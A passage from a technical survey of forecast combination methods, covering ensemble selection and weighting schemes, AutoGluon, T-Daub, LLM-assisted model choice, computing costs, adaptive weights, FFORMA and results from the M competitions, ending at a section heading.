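Gastinger and colleagues compared greedy selection with many other ways of combining nine standard methods. They used about 16,000 series from the M3, M4 and M5 competitions and from US economic data, and treated each series separately. The group with the best average ranks contained only plain averages and averages weighted by simple formulas. A plain average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and TBATS (a method for series with several seasonal patterns) had the best average rank of all.

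That average was a safe choice, but it was rarely the most accurate for a particular series. An ensemble had the lowest error on 71.3% of the series, but no single ensemble method clearly stood out. These results fit the estimation-error explanation of the forecast combination puzzle.

Running every ensemble method on every series takes a lot of computing, so Gastinger and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which of 54 ensemble configurations would do well on a series, based on features such as seasonality. Across 1,632 new series, the best configuration on a shortlist of about 11 had an average rank of about 7.5, compared with about 13.5 for a shortlist of four or five. These figures assume that the forecaster picks the best configuration on the shortlist, which is only possible in hindsight.

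### AutoGluon-TimeSeries

AutoGluon-TimeSeries, a free forecasting library from Amazon, uses greedy selection by default. It fits a varied pool of local and global models, then makes 100 picks using their forecasts for the validation window. All the series in a dataset share the resulting weights, unlike in the study by Gastinger and colleagues. For quantile forecasts, the library averages the members' values at each quantile level.

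The developers included many kinds of model with default settings instead of searching for the best settings for a few. Such a search takes time and can overfit the validation data. If some models fail to train, the library still produces a forecast as long as at least one succeeds.

Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues (2023) compared the *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* library with seven other methods on 29 datasets, with a limit of four hours per dataset. The library had the lowest MASE on 19 datasets and took 33 minutes on average. The second-best method was the median of automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta forecasts, which did especially well on small datasets such as those from the first and third M competitions. Shchur and colleagues suggest that a simple median may work better than learned selection when data are scarce. However, the median did not finish within six hours on three datasets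 with very long series.

They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered most. For the last column, they rescaled the errors on each dataset to between 0 and 1 and then averaged them. Lower values are better.

| Version | Datasets on which it beat all seven rivals | Average rescaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, 4 hours | 19 | 0.073 |
| Full system, 10 minutes | 14 | 0.099 |
| No statistical models | 16 | 0.094 |
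| No tabular models, such as boosted trees | 15 | 0.085 |
| No neural networks | 15 | 0.124 |
| Best single model instead of a combination | 7 | 0.177 |

Using only the best single model hurt AutoGluon's results more than removing any family of models. The combination did much better with a ten-minute limit than a single selected model did with a four-hour limit. Kayaalp and colleagues, however, gained little from the same greedy algorithm in the Chroma portfolios. One likely reason is that all of Chroma's members have the same design, whereas AutoGluon's pool mixes very different ones.

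The documentation page AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* lists several alternatives to the default:

- a plain average or a median of all the models
- greedy selection for each series separately, with the average of these weights for any new series
- linear and nonlinear stackers
- multi-layer stacking, for example with three validation windows for the second layer and two for the third

Users of the linear stacker can prune members by setting a threshold below which a weight becomes zero. The library then shares that weight among the other members. The default threshold is zero, so this pruning is off by default. The median and the stackers also exclude, by default, any model whose loss is more than ten times the median loss of the pool.

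Whether the second rule removes a method depends on the error measure. In the second shop, the median of the four mean squared errors is 7.5, so the limit is 75 and the rule drops D. The mean absolute errors are 2, 2, 3 and 13, so the limit is 25 and the rule keeps D. The rule can remove a model that has broken down, but with absolute errors it may keep a poor one.

Google took an approach in 2020 that used more computing power. Its system, described in *Using AutoML for Time Series Forecasting* (Liang and Lu, 2020), searched through many neural network designs and combined the best ones it found. It came 138th of 5,558 entrants in the M5 competition without human intervention. The search used 500 processors for two hours, while the other entrants had almost four months to build their models. Liang and Lu credit the variety of the top models with making the forecasts more robust, but give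 no result for the best model alone.

### Dropping methods before full training

The simplest way to avoid fully training the whole pool is successive halving. The system trains all candidates on a small part of the data, drops the worse half, doubles the amount of data and repeats. With 16 candidates, it trains all of them on 1/16 of the data, eight on 1/8, four on 1/4, two on half and the last one on everything. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, each round takes as long as training one model fully, so all five rounds take as long as five full trainings instead of 16. To build an ensemble, the system can stop halving earlier and fully train the remaining candidates.

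Successive halving relies on early rankings to predict the final ones, which puts methods that need more data to perform well at a disadvantage. Suppose a simple method has a MASE of 1.0 with any amount of data, while a neural network has 1.5 with an eighth of the data, 1.2 with a quarter and 0.8 with all of it. Successive halving could drop the network in the first round, even though it would be the better method in the end. The same can happen to a seasonal method fitted to only 12 months of sales, because one December isn't enough to distinguish a regular Christmas peak from an unusually good month.

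An ensemble may lose more than one accurate forecast in this way. Flexible models such as neural networks often need more data than exponential smoothing does. If the early rounds remove them all, the remaining members may be similar and make similar errors.

A fairer approach is to consider how fast each method is improving. *Selecting Near-Optimal Learners via Incremental Data Allocation* (Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Tesauro, 2016) presents an algorithm called DAUB (data allocation using upper bounds). It was designed for classifiers, which sort examples into categories, so it measures accuracy instead of error. DAUB first trains every classifier on three small samples of increasing size. It then estimates the highest accuracy each could reach with all the data, and gives more data to the one with the highest estimate.

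The estimate extends the recent improvement in a straight line. Suppose there are 4,000 training examples, and X's accuracy rises from 60% with 500 examples to 66% with 1,000. At that rate, the remaining 3,000 examples would add 36 percentage points, for a total of 102%, which is impossible. DAUB therefore caps the estimate at X's accuracy on the training examples, say 85%. With the same increase in examples, Y's accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, so its estimate is 71 + 6 = 77%. X has the higher estimate, so it gets more data next, although Y is more accurate so far.

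If X then reaches only 67% with 2,000 examples, its estimate falls to 69% and Y gets the next batch. DAUB keeps X and can return to it if Y's estimate later falls below 69%. Sabharwal and colleagues argue that suspending a classifier is better than dropping it permanently, because dropping one permanently is safe only if done very cautiously. For simplicity, this example uses two points to find the rate of improvement, but DAUB fits a line through the last three because real measurements are noisy.

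The straight line gives a reliable upper limit only if more data never reduces accuracy and each further example helps less than the one before. Time series can break both conditions. Adding older sales data may make a forecast worse if customers' habits have changed. A seasonal method may hardly improve until it has two full years of data and then improve suddenly, so a line through its early results would underestimate its later accuracy.

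IBM's AutoAI-TS adapts DAUB to time series. Shah, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *AutoAI-TS*, call their version T-Daub. It ranks pipelines, each of which consists of a forecasting method and the steps that prepare its data:

1. Set aside the end of the training data as a validation window.
2. Train every pipeline on a short stretch of data just before this window, and score its forecasts. Repeat this with longer stretches, each reaching further back in time.
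3. Fit a straight line to each pipeline's scores, and use it to predict the score with all the data. Rank the pipelines by this prediction.
4. Give more data to the top pipeline only, score it again and update its prediction. If another pipeline now ranks first, that one gets the next and larger amount. Continue until the amount of data reaches the full length.
5. Train the highest-ranked pipelines on everything before the validation window, and rank them by their actual scores.

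DAUB draws its examples at random, but T-Daub always includes the most recent observations, so its early rounds use data from shortly before the period to be forecast. However, a short recent stretch may contain too few seasonal cycles. If the series is too short for several rounds, T-Daub trains every pipeline on all the data.

Shah and colleagues tested AutoAI-TS with ten pipelines on 62 single series, against ten other forecasting tools with default settings. It had the best average rank, coming first on 17 series and second on 11. Its training time was in the middle of the range, shorter than that of the neural networks DeepAR and N-BEATS but longer than that of Facebook's Prophet. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much time T-Daub saved compared with fully training all ten pipelines, or whether it missed a better pipeline.

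T-Daub also ranks each pipeline separately, so its ranking would not favor C over B in the second shop. A system that uses early elimination to build an ensemble should therefore keep more candidates than the ensemble needs, then choose the final members with a method such as greedy selection.

### Letting a language model choose

A forecaster can often rule out some methods without training them at all, for example by looking at a plot of the series. TimeSeriesScientist leaves this judgement to a large language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSeriesScientist*, describe the process for a single series:

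1. The language model examines statistics and plots of the series, and decides how to handle outliers and missing values.
2. It chooses candidates from a library of 21 methods, ranging from a random walk to a transformer, and gives a reason for each choice.
3. The system tries various settings for each candidate and keeps the few methods with the lowest percentage errors on the validation data.
4. The language model chooses a way to combine them, and the system fixes any weights before the test.

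In one example with hourly electricity data, the language model detected strong seasonality and selected ARIMA, Prophet and exponential smoothing. It then gave more weight to the methods that captured the seasonal pattern.

The language model chooses among three kinds of combination, and Zhao and colleagues give a guideline for each. It should use the best method alone if the runner-up's loss is at least 5% higher. Otherwise it can take a weighted average in which more accurate methods count more, with limits that prevent any method from dominating. If the forecasts disagree strongly, it should use a median or a trimmed mean.

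The 5% guideline can discard useful members. In the second shop, B's mean squared error is 25% higher than A's, so the guideline would select only A. That gives an error of 4, compared with 0.22 for greedy selection. The trimmed mean drops only the highest and lowest 10% of forecasts by default, so in a small ensemble it works like a plain average.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on eight datasets covering electricity, weather, exchange rates and influenza. Its mean absolute error was lower than that of five language models on all eight datasets, and on average 38.2% lower than that of the second-best method in this comparison. Compared with statistical methods, the average reduction was 10.4%. Linear regression sometimes matched or slightly beat the system at short horizons.

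The comparison with language models is a fairly easy test, because some of them forecast very badly. On one electricity dataset, GPT-4o alone had an average percentage error of 184%, compared with 23% for TimeSeriesScientist. The 10.4% reduction is a better measure of the system's value.

Removing the data cleaning raised the error by 41.8% on average, removing the analysis of the series by 28.3%, and removing the search for good settings by 36.2%. None of these experiments isolated the choice of combination. To do that, researchers would have to give greedy selection the same candidates and compare the results. Much of the benefit may come from cleaning the data and tuning the methods, which a conventional system could also do.

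The process also takes more computing per series than greedy selection with shared weights. Zhao and colleagues had a limited budget, so they tested only 25 slices of each dataset. A retailer with 28,000 products would have to repeat the process for each one or find a way to share the choices among similar products. The system also produces a written report explaining its choices, which may justify the extra computing for a few important series.

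### The cost of each extra member

Adding members to an ensemble improves accuracy less and less, but the computing time keeps rising. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) measured both effects for plain averages of global models on two retail datasets, M5, with daily sales of 28,298 Walmart products, and VN1, with weekly sales of 15,053 products from various online sellers. The pool had ten models: linear regression, four tree-based methods and five neural networks. Two, a random forest and an LSTM, ran only on VN1.

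For each dataset, Zanotti combined the two, three, four and five most accurate models, then did the same with the fastest ones. The table gives the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which compares squared errors with those of a naive forecast, and the average quantile loss. Lower is better for both. The computing times assume weekly retraining.

| Forecast | M5: RMSSE | M5: quantile loss | M5: hours | VN1: RMSSE | VN1: quantile loss | VN1: minutes |
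|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single model | 0.755 | 0.258 | 4.3 | 1.543 | 2.492 | 16 |
| 2 most accurate | 0.757 | 0.255 | 16.6 | 1.472 | 2.369 | 37 |
| 3 most accurate | 0.757 | 0.256 | 19.8 | 1.517 | 2.410 | 58 |
| 5 most accurate | 0.763 | 0.251 | 30.6 | 1.544 | 2.375 | 481 |
| 2 fastest | 0.814 | 0.230 | 6.1 | 5.719 | 2.545 | 13 |
| 3 fastest | 0.776 | 0.223 | 10.3 | 5.536 | 2.588 | 26 |
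| 5 fastest | 0.763 | 0.220 | 21.1 | 3.672 | 2.339 | 61 |

On M5, the best single model was XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and it had a lower RMSSE than every ensemble. Adding LightGBM, a similar program, took almost four times as long and made the point forecasts very slightly worse. On VN1, the best single model was a simple neural network. Averaging it with N-BEATS lowered the RMSSE by 4.6% and took 21 minutes longer.

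Using more than two accurate models did not improve the RMSSE further on either dataset. On VN1, adding a random forest as the fourth member raised the computing time from 58 minutes to almost eight hours and made the RMSSE slightly worse. A forecaster should therefore check the computing time of each candidate individually, because one slow member can take longer than all the others combined.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the ensembles of accurate models. Their members are exactly the models with the lowest RMSSE in the final results, so they seem to have been chosen after those results were known. A forecaster choosing on a validation window might have picked a worse pair. The figure for the best single model is probably overstated for the same reason.

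The ensembles of fast models did well on M5 but badly on VN1. On M5, the ensemble of the four fastest models had a quantile loss of 0.218, about 15% lower than the best single model's 0.256, although its point forecasts were slightly less accurate than XGBoost's. The lower quantile loss could be worth the extra time for a shop that uses quantile forecasts to decide how much to stock.

Speed alone is not a safe way to choose members. On VN1, an ensemble of the two fastest models, XGBoost and linear regression, had an RMSSE of 5.719, compared with 1.890 for XGBoost alone and 6.549 for linear regression alone. Adding CatBoost, which is tree-based like XGBoost, hardly helped, because its own RMSSE was 5.762. The problem was less visible in the quantile loss, probably because it doesn't square the errors. A quick check on a validation window would have shown that linear regression and CatBoost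 were weak, and greedy selection could have left them out.

### Retraining less often

A forecaster can also reduce computation without changing the members by retraining them less often. The models still receive the latest sales as inputs, but their parameters stay the same between retraining dates. Zanotti tested ten schedules for each dataset, from retraining every week to training once and using the same models for a year.

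Retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut the computing time by about a third on M5 and by almost half on VN1, with little loss of accuracy in the point forecasts. With no retraining for a year, the RMSSE of the ensembles of fast models rose by less than 2% on M5 and less than 5% on VN1. The ensembles of accurate models were even more stable.

Quantile forecasts depended more on the retraining schedule. On M5, they got steadily worse as retraining became less frequent. On VN1, they improved until retraining was about every four weeks, then got worse. Zanotti recommends monthly retraining as a compromise, or less frequent retraining if only point forecasts matter.

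Zanotti estimated the computing cost for a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour. Based on the M5 results, an average ensemble would cost about $2.25 million with weekly retraining, more than three times as much as an average single model. Without retraining, it would cost about $500,000, roughly twice as much as a single model.

A system can choose its members once and reuse them for later forecasts. When Kayaalp and colleagues tested Chroma on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, they selected the models on the first window of each task and kept them for all later windows. This avoids running the whole portfolio for every new forecast.

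Both savings depend on fairly stable data. According to Zanotti, accuracy fell only slightly because the two datasets had no major shifts, and infrequent retraining may be less reliable when patterns change.

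## Can membership and weights follow changes in the data?

Ensemble members chosen once and kept for a year may not stay accurate, because a series can pass through several regimes, periods that differ in trend, seasonality or volatility. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination*, give these regime changes as the reason the relative accuracy of methods varies over time. For example, a method without a trend does well while sales are flat but falls behind once they start to grow. In a comparison of oil price forecasts, *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* found that a vector autoregression, which forecasts several linked variables together, did well in the volatile years 2003–2008 and 2020–2024 but badly in the calmer years 2009–2014.

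Rankings also persist to some extent, which is why past errors are useful. In *Dynamic Combination of Forecasts Generated by Diversification Procedures*, Lemke, Riedel and Gabrys build on earlier evidence that good and bad methods tend to stay that way. They sorted 24 forecasts of airline cancellations into three or four clusters by past error variance, dropped the worst cluster and averaged the rest, so the number dropped depended on the data, unlike in fixed-share pruning. The average beat the best single forecast at all 22 dates before departure, by 2% to 37%. However, the test covered only ten weeks on 16 routes, and keeping the best of eight clusterings may have exaggerated the gains.

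### How much of the past should count?

The simplest way to follow changes is to judge the methods only on a recent window of data. A short window adapts quickly but is noisy. Suppose method A's monthly loss is 0.5 lower than method B's on average, and the difference varies independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 1. Then conditions change, and B becomes better by the same margin.

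| Window | Risk of ranking A and B wrongly in a stable period | Months after the change until their average losses are expected to be equal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16% | 2 |
| 16 months | 2% | 8 |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 18 |

The 36-month window will usually be out of date if conditions change every year, but if they change every ten years, the four-month window causes needless mistakes.

A forgetting factor gradually reduces the influence of errors as they age, which avoids a sharp cut-off. With a factor of 0.9 a month, an error from a year earlier counts 28% as much as the latest one.

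The oil price study tested Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models whose past forecasts assigned higher probability to the actual outcomes. Computing the weights from a rolling 24-month window instead of the full sample lowered the root mean squared error by 4% for forecasts one month ahead, 11% for three months and 2% for six. For three months ahead, the full-sample weights did worse than equal weights.

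### Weighting methods by their total loss

Exponential weighting updates the weights after every outcome. It needs losses on a scale from 0 to 1, so the forecaster first divides them by the largest loss that could occur. The lecture notes by Gopalan and Ranjan (2015), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, give these steps:

1. Give each of the N methods a weight of 1.
2. Forecast with the weighted average, dividing each weight by their sum.
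3. When the outcome is known, calculate each method's loss.
4. Multiply each method's weight by exp(−h × loss), and return to step 2.

At every step, a method's weight is proportional to exp(−h × its total past loss), where the learning rate h determines how strongly the weights react to losses.

In the second shop, suppose that no forecast can miss by more than 20 units. The loss is then the absolute error divided by 20. With h = 1, the weights develop as follows:

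| Month | A | B | C | D | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 28% | 29% | 25% | 18% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 27% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 32% | 34% | 26% | 7% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 28% | 4% | – |

The four errors add up to 9.2 units, compared with 14 for equal weights and 8 for A or B alone. Each month's weights depend only on earlier months, so this comparison doesn't use hindsight, unlike the pruning examples.

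Exponential weighting comes with a guarantee. Its proof follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N:

- After T steps, W is at least as large as the best method's own weight, exp(−h × L_best), where L_best is that method's total loss.
- At each step, ln W falls by at least h times the combination's loss, minus h²/8. This holds if the loss is convex, as squared and absolute errors are, because the loss of an average forecast is then no larger than the average loss.

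Adding up the steps and comparing the two limits on W gives

total loss of the combination − L_best ≤ (ln N)/h + hT/8

The first term grows as h shrinks, because the weights take longer to move towards the best method, while the second grows with h, because the weights change too sharply. The limit is smallest at h = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). For 10 methods and 200 steps, h is 0.30 and the limit is about 15.2, or 0.076 per step. With 100 methods, the limit rises only to 21.5.

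The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise, so the guarantee holds even if the series changes in the worst possible way. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that this approach judges a forecaster by accumulated loss because risk is undefined without a probability model.

The limit is weak over short periods, though. For 10 methods and 24 months, it is 0.22 a month, which is of little use if typical losses are around 0.1. Choosing the best h also requires knowing T in advance. A forecaster who doesn't know T can restart the procedure over periods that double in length, but this makes the limit 3.4 times as large.

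### Letting methods rest and return

Exponential weighting never removes a method completely, since exp(−h × cumulative loss) is always above zero. But a method can take a long time to recover. Suppose its loss is 0.1 higher than the leader's at each step for 1,000 steps, and then 0.1 lower. It needs another 1,000 steps to catch up, even though it is the better method throughout that time.

Fixed-share rules shorten this delay. After each update, the forecaster takes a small share of every weight, such as 1%, and divides the total equally among the methods in the pool. With ten methods, this keeps every weight at or above 0.1%. At h = 0.3, the recovering method would catch up with the old leader in at most about 230 steps.

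Some methods should forecast only under certain conditions. A model of heating demand, for instance, is of little use in July. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) reviews rules for such specialists, adapts fixed-share rules to them, and applies both to electricity consumption in Slovakia and France. The basic specialist rule keeps an inactive method's weight and rescales the active methods' weights to sum to one for the forecast. If three methods have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last one is inactive, the other two count 0.625 and 0.375 until it returns.

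Resting a method saves computing time, but a method with a tiny weight still has to run. To reduce the computing needed, Cerqueira and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the forecasts of a whole ensemble. On 90 datasets with 30 models each, the single model was about as accurate as the ensembles with changing weights and needed far less computing.

### Predicting which member will fail

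Dynamic selection uses only the member with the lowest error in the recent window. It adapts quickly but gives up the benefit of averaging, and it can switch members because of noise.

Arbitration instead gives larger weights to members with smaller predicted errors. For each member, the forecaster trains a second model on past cases to predict the size of the member's next error from recent values of the series. If a method tends to fail after a sharp rise in sales, its error model can learn this and lower the method's weight after the next rise, before the method fails again, but a window can do so only after the failure.

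Cerqueira and Torgo tested these rules on 3,568 series, forecasting up to 18 steps ahead with the 30 models left after pruning. They used windows of 50 observations and random forests as the error models. Only arbitration and weights based on the recent window had a lower median error than equal weights. Arbitration beat equal weights by more than 1% on about 40% of the series and lost by more than 1% on about 25%.

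The advantage shrank as the horizon grew. Five of the eight rules did better than equal weights one step ahead, but only two did 18 steps ahead. This may be partly because a forecaster learns the error of an 18-step forecast 18 steps later, when conditions may have changed again. Cerqueira and Torgo also tried separate weights for each step of the horizon, but this made no considerable difference. The two best rules did best when they used the first step's weights for every step.

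Dynamic selection, exponential weighting and fixed-share weighting were near the bottom of the ranking. This is consistent with the guarantee for exponential weighting, which compares it with the best single method. An equal-weights combination can outperform that method, so a weighting rule can perform nearly as well as the best method and still do worse than equal weights.

### Weights that drift over time

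Another approach assumes that the right weights are unknown and drift over time. The 2025 Bayesian work on oil prices gives each model a hidden score and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It tracks 1,000 possible sets of scores, lets each drift at random, and favours the sets whose weighted forecasts came closest to the actual price. One version also raises the score of a model whose current forecasts differ from the others'.

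The test combined five models and covered 1992 to August 2024. For forecasts one month ahead, the root mean squared error was 2.24 with equal weights, 1.51 with drifting weights, and 1.34 with both drifting weights and the diversity term. With both, the error was 42% lower than with equal weights for US inflation and 28% lower for GDP growth.

These gains are probably inflated. As printed, the algorithm updates each month's weights with that month's actual price before forecasting that price. If the experiments followed that order, they contain leakage. The researchers also chose the starting values by their forecast scores, apparently on the same data they used for the comparison. One month ahead, no single oil model had an error below 2.23, and the rolling 24-month weights lowered the error only to 2.15.

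Even so, the drifting weights did poorly in one episode, the oil price collapse of 2008 and early 2009. Their point forecasts became less accurate relative to a no-change forecast, especially three and six months ahead. One month ahead, two of the five models coped well with the collapse, and equal weights benefited from them immediately. The trained influenza median had a similar problem in 2024–25. Adaptation helps only if the new conditions last longer than the weights take to adjust.

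### Learning from other series

A shop with two years of sales has too few errors to learn how its best method changes, but thousands of other series may show which methods suit which kind of series. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *FFORMA*, introduced, learns from such a collection. It came second in the M4 competition. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the steps:

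1. Hold back the end of every series in the collection.
2. From the remaining data, calculate 42 features of each series, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how closely each value resembles the previous one.
3. Forecast the held-back values with nine well-known methods, and record the errors.
4. Train gradient-boosted trees to turn the features into a score yᵢ for each method. The weights are exp(yᵢ) divided by the sum of all nine such terms.
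5. For a new forecast, calculate the features from the full series, and combine the nine methods with the resulting weights.

For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for three methods give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights can change when a series develops a trend, even if no method has made a large error yet.

The trees learn to minimise the weighted average of the members' own errors. According to Montero-Manso, this makes the weights less prone to overfitting than an unrestricted combination. However, the average does not fall when members' errors cancel. With perfect knowledge of the second shop's errors, minimising it would put all the weight on A.

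FFORMA builds its prediction intervals more simply, by combining the interval widths of Theta, naive and seasonal naive. Each step of the horizon has its own set of weights, which is the same for every series.

Kang and colleagues object that someone has to choose the features, and that short series give unreliable estimates of them. Their successor to FFORMA uses the forecasts instead. For each pair of methods, it takes the mean squared difference between their forecasts and divides it by the sum over all pairs. For A, B and C in the second shop, the differences of 1, 26 and 25 become 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48. The trees can learn from other series which method is usually right when the forecasts disagree in this way, though these numbers alone don't show which forecast is right.

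Kang and colleagues used eight methods, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared both the upper and lower interval limits, so each series had 56 features. The table gives the MASE on the M4 data and on 955 monthly sales series from a North American food manufacturer.

| Weights | M4: all series | M4: monthly | M4: hourly | Food sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.904 | 0.981 | 3.332 | 0.956 |
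| FFORMA | 1.559 | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.960 |
| Diversity | 1.548 | 0.892 | 0.854 | 0.937 |
| Both sets of features | 1.551 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.937 |

On M4, the diversity features did about as well as FFORMA's 42 features, and the difference in average rank was not significant. Both did far better than equal weights, especially on hourly data, where the pool contained methods unsuitable for many series. Kang and colleagues left pruning for future work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from dropping those methods and averaging the rest.

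On the food sales, FFORMA did slightly worse than equal weights, although its prediction intervals were better. The features may have been too unreliable because there were fewer than 1,000 training series, each with 27 months of data. The diversity weights lowered the MASE by 2%.

In the later *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) significantly outperformed FFORMA on M4 by generating features automatically and using a more diverse pool. Li and colleagues describe a version that turns each series into an image and extracts features with image-recognition software. They also suggest generating artificial series when a forecaster has too few real ones to train on.

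### Separate weights for each variable

Measurements in intensive-care records behave very differently from one another. Fracarolli and Riezler therefore gave each of their 94 variables its own weights, which stayed the same over time and for all patients in a database. For heart rate in one database, the weight was spread over the neural networks, and the method of repeating the last value got none. For lactate, which hospitals measure far less often, that method got the largest weight, 29%.

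The table compares several rules by how much they reduced the mean squared error of the best single model, averaged over five databases.

| Rule | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Best single member for each variable | 3.8% |
| Same five members for all variables, equal weights | 4.9% |
| Best five members for each variable, equal weights | 7.0% |
| One set of non-negative learned weights for all variables | 7.1% |
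| Unrestricted learned weights for each variable | 4.9% |
| Non-negative learned weights for each variable | 9.2% |

Choosing five members separately for each variable gained 2.1 percentage points over using the same five everywhere, even with equal weights. Learning separate weights for each variable gained another 2.1 points, but only when negative weights were not allowed. With unrestricted weights, the ensemble did worse than the best single model on one database because some variables had too few observations to estimate the weights.

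To protect such variables, Fracarolli and Riezler mixed the learned weights with weights based only on the members' ranking. With n observations, the learned weights made up n/(n + 500) of the mixture, so for a variable with 50 observations, about 91% came from the ranking-based weights. They chose this mixture as their main method because it had done best during development. On the test data it reduced the error by 8.7%, slightly less than the unmixed weights did, mainly because it did worse on one database.

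Combining forecasts helped most for the variables measured least often. It reduced the error by 11.9% for the third of variables with the fewest observations and by 3.1% for the third with the most.

When the researchers added gradient-boosted trees to the pool, the trees became the best single model on all five databases. The combination with separate learned weights was still 2.9% to 5.9% more accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant on one database. Equal weights no longer beat the trees significantly on any database.

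## Does mixing different kinds of method make forecasts more robust?

A mixed ensemble could be more robust by being more accurate on average, avoiding very bad forecasts, or staying accurate when the data change. Researchers can test average accuracy with the mean error across many series, but to test for very bad forecasts they need the largest errors, such as the 95th percentile across series or the worst result across many kinds of data. To test whether an ensemble stays accurate when the data change, they have to measure its errors after the change.

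The second shop shows that the answers can differ. The table gives absolute errors, and C's bias again disappears in month five.

| Forecast | Average error, months 1 to 4 | Largest error, months 1 to 4 | Error in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |

Over the first four months, the combination has the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error. In month five, its error is twice its earlier average, and B and C both have smaller errors.

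### Combinations in the M competitions

Mixed ensembles owe much of their reputation to the M4 competition of 2018. By the organisers' count, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* reports that pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical ones and worse still than combinations.

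The top three entries combined methods in different ways. Slawek Smyl's winning hybrid used exponential smoothing formulas to track each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network trained on many series to forecast the rest. FFORMA, in second place, used machine learning only to set the weights of the methods it combined. Pawlikowski and Chorowska's third-placed entry combined statistical methods.

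The M5 competition had a different outcome. Teams forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*), and tree-based methods dominated the top ranks for both point forecasts and uncertainty (*Forecasting with trees*, 2021). The winner of the accuracy track was again a combination, but it used only one family of methods, averaging several LightGBM models with equal weights. Only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, a simple exponential smoothing method. In Zanotti's later tests on M5 data, XGBoost alone gave more accurate point forecasts than any ensemble.

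M6 covered 100 publicly traded assets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that participants found it very hard to outperform the market consistently. It also credits the "wisdom of crowds" with adding value, but this refers to pooling the views of participants, who may have used similar methods.

These placings don't show how much mixing contributed, because the winning teams may also have had better individual methods, cleaner data or more careful tuning. To isolate the effect of mixing, researchers would have to compare each combination with its individual methods and with an equally accurate pool of methods from a single family. The M4 and M5 rankings also used average errors, which are a poor measure of rare failures.

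### A combination against its own members

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, measured typical and worst-case accuracy. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, including seasonal patterns, a sudden shift in level and growth that levels off. Each process had four versions, from 24 to 200 observations long, which gave 36 scenarios of 200 series each. Every method forecast 12 steps ahead.

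The combination was the plain average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts. The researchers also tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that Google released in August 2026. For each scenario, they divided each method's MASE by that of the most accurate method, so 1 is the best possible score. The last column leaves out the two scenarios with only two years of seasonal data.

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst with more than two seasonal cycles |
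|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The combination was safer than Theta or ETS but less accurate than ARIMA, in both the median and the worst scenario. The combination's worst result came from 24-month seasonal series. With so little data, the automatic ARIMA and ETS programs almost always selected models without seasonality, so averaging their forecasts could not restore the seasonal pattern. Seasonal naive, which was not in the combination, did well because it repeats last year's values without estimating anything. Taking the median of the three forecasts instead of the mean made the combination slightly worse overall.

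The worst-case ratios depend on the methods used for comparison. In a variant of the test with random parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves. The lowest worst-case ratio among them was 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, mainly because seasonal naive was no longer given the right period. Pretrained models were not safe in general either. In the original test, four besides TimesFM-3, including Chronos-2 and TiRex, had worst-case ratios between 2.18 and 3.06.

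The combination did better on real data. Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series, giving each method either the full history of each series or only the most recent part. The table shows the average MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
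| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |

On the M4 series, the combination beat its best member by 1% to 4%, whatever the length of the history. One likely reason for the difference from the simulations is that each simulated scenario contained a single process, so one method could be right for all 200 series, and combining it with others only made the forecasts less accurate. The M4 series are much more varied, and the best member changes from one series to the next.

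On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, the combination 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607. The differences were not statistically significant. The test period came after TimesFM-3's documented training data, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

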